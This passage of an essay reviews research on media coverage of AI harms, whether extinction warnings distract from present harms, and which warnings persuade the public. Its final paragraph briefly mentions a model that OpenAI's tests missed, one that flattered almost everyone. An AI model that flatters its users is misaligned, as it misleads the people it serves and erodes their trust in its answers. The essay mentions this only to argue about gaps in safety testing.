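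The most useful figures come from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects. They came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks featured in 7.24 per cent of the articles and privacy in 13.6 per cent. If the two subjects had turned up independently of each other, about 1 per cent of the articles would have contained both:

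0.136 × 0.0724 ≈ 0.0098

16,312 × 0.0098 ≈ 160

If the study's labels are roughly right, fewer than one in 13 of these articles could have moved from an everyday harm to human extinction, because the rest didn't mention an existential risk. The study doesn't report how many articles discussed both, and an article can discuss both without confusing them. Coverage may have changed considerably since 2024, and the study didn't cover social media, where the confusion may be more common.

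Conflation would not be very hard to measure directly. Researchers could collect articles that mention both an everyday harm and a catastrophe and ask two people to judge independently whether each article states how one leads to the other.

### What happens when people read about doom

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

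One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read five about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. The researchers realised that this question combined different things, so they introduced separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures.

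Stories about AI causing an existential catastrophe made people more worried about one. They raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. People still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

The results for immediate harm were less consistent. In the first experiment, doom stories slightly increased concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm. In the second, they lowered ratings of its impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics would have predicted. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After correction for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and it disappeared in the larger third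 experiment. So Hoes and Gilardi are justified in saying that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

The experiments show that people can distinguish between existential and immediate risks. In a statistical analysis of the ratings, the two kinds formed separate groups. People who rated one existential risk highly tended to rate other existential risks highly, but not necessarily immediate ones. Oddly, participants rated the impact of both kinds about equally, although human extinction would be incomparably worse than widespread job losses. People may not use the top of a ten-point scale in a way that captures such differences.

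#### What a rating can't tell us

A reader can become more worried about extinction and stay just as worried about biased software, because rating one risk higher doesn't require rating the other lower. But a legislator with limited time has to choose which hearing to attend. The experiments studied ordinary people who had just read a few headlines, so they can't show how years of such news affect legislators, funders or editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as open. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

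### The case for calling it a distraction

The critics' strongest argument is that vivid stories about superintelligence can take up more of governments' limited time, staff and money for AI than the evidence deserves. These stories also make the people who build AI look like the natural experts on its dangers, while a woman who lost a job because of a biased hiring program isn't invited to the summit. AI companies can then look responsible by supporting rules for models that don't exist yet, which cost them little now, while resisting rules for products they already sell.

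An executive may sincerely fear extinction, and a minister may sincerely want to prevent it, but the harm comes from the everyday problems they leave unaddressed. If lawmakers spend two years negotiating a law on catastrophic risk and put off action on everyday harms, people will continue to suffer fraud, false arrest and harassment during that time.

Swoboda and colleagues turned the published versions of this argument into two premises. The first states that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second states that, if it has these effects, it distracts from present harm. (One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in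 training the most powerful models.)

They examined each effect in turn:

- Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction.
- Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but the tobacco and energy industries also had great influence, and they usually played down the risks of their products.
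- Companies still respond to present harm when it threatens their reputation. In February 2024, Google took a feature of its image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.
- California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They also rejected the second premise, because concern about one danger of AI can draw attention to the others. They conceded some trade-offs. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. But they judged the claim of distraction "largely unsupported".

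Their analysis shows how much of the argument rests on assertion, but it doesn't refute the best version. They word the first premise so that it requires all four effects, though a critic needs only one that is strong enough. Their counterexamples are also individual events, and one became weaker when Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, in September 2025. But two weeks later he signed another law, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California legislated on both subjects within a month, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of attention.

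A proper test would track legislatures over time to see whether they hold fewer hearings on present harms, and budget less for addressing them, after a surge of news about extinction. If they usually did, the critics would have a much stronger case than they do now.

### Which warnings move people?

Some campaigners worry that people won't act on warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

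Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. The researchers have a stake in the answer, because they work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want the public to demand stricter AI rules. They also accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they can't have welcomed the result.

Because people must choose between messages, they can't call every one important. But the method measures only the messages' relative strength, so even the weakest might persuade many people. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician.

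Warnings about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than warnings about existential risk, which scored lowest. People may therefore care more about catastrophe than that lowest score suggests, and may respond better when they can picture how it would happen.

A longer argument may also persuade people when a single sentence does not. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. But these people had chosen to attend, and Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The result is weak evidence about the public, but it suggests that interested listeners can follow the argument without a story about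 an app.

#### Harms that people overlook

People notice some everyday harms far more than others, which is another difficulty for campaigners who start from everyday experience. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot and asked about half of them what could go wrong. Of their answers, 27.8 per cent mentioned poor-quality output and 26.7 per cent mentioned invented facts. Hardly any mentioned malicious use or how companies collect data.

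The result is limited because some 93 per cent of participants already used generative AI, so they weren't typical of the country. They also had to imagine being the user in most scenarios, which may have made them less likely to think of criminals. Still, the police warnings about selfies concern the kind of harm that these participants overlooked.

Context also changed their answers. People worried about wasted time or false beliefs when the chatbot helped with a quiz, but about injury when it suggested recipes for a guest with a nut allergy, even though the researchers had based both scenarios on the same kind of error. This is another reason to distrust polls about "AI risk" that don't specify what the AI is doing.

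### What campaigners gain, and what they risk

Campaigners have good reasons to raise everyday harm and catastrophe together. Parents, trade unions and people who fear extinction can form a coalition larger than any one of those groups, and real victims are more persuasive than hypothetical ones. Trippenbach and colleagues report that American searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They hope such concerns will build support for wider controls on AI.

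But they also write that vivid stories of present harm are useful "regardless of how common they may be", while acknowledging that a memorable case can make people overestimate how often such harm happens. A campaign that relies on this effect may win attention by misinforming its audience, and it gives opponents an easy way to discredit its other claims. If a campaigner exaggerates the danger of a selfie filter and nothing happens, people may trust the next warning less, even if it concerns an engineered virus. Nobody seems to have measured how much trust would be lost.

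Mixing the two issues also carries a political risk. If parents demand safer chatbots for teenagers, a company can add parental controls and the government can declare the problem solved, without any change to the company's most powerful models. The controls would help teenagers, but they wouldn't reduce the catastrophic risk that led some campaigners to join the coalition. Bereaved families might also feel used if they learned that their allies cared mainly about something else.

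Campaigners can avoid much of this confusion by saying which danger worries them most and how they think the two are connected. For example, they can fairly argue that OpenAI's tests missed a model that flattered almost everyone, so its tests might miss something worse. That argument starts from something that happened, and OpenAI can answer it by showing what its tests now catch.
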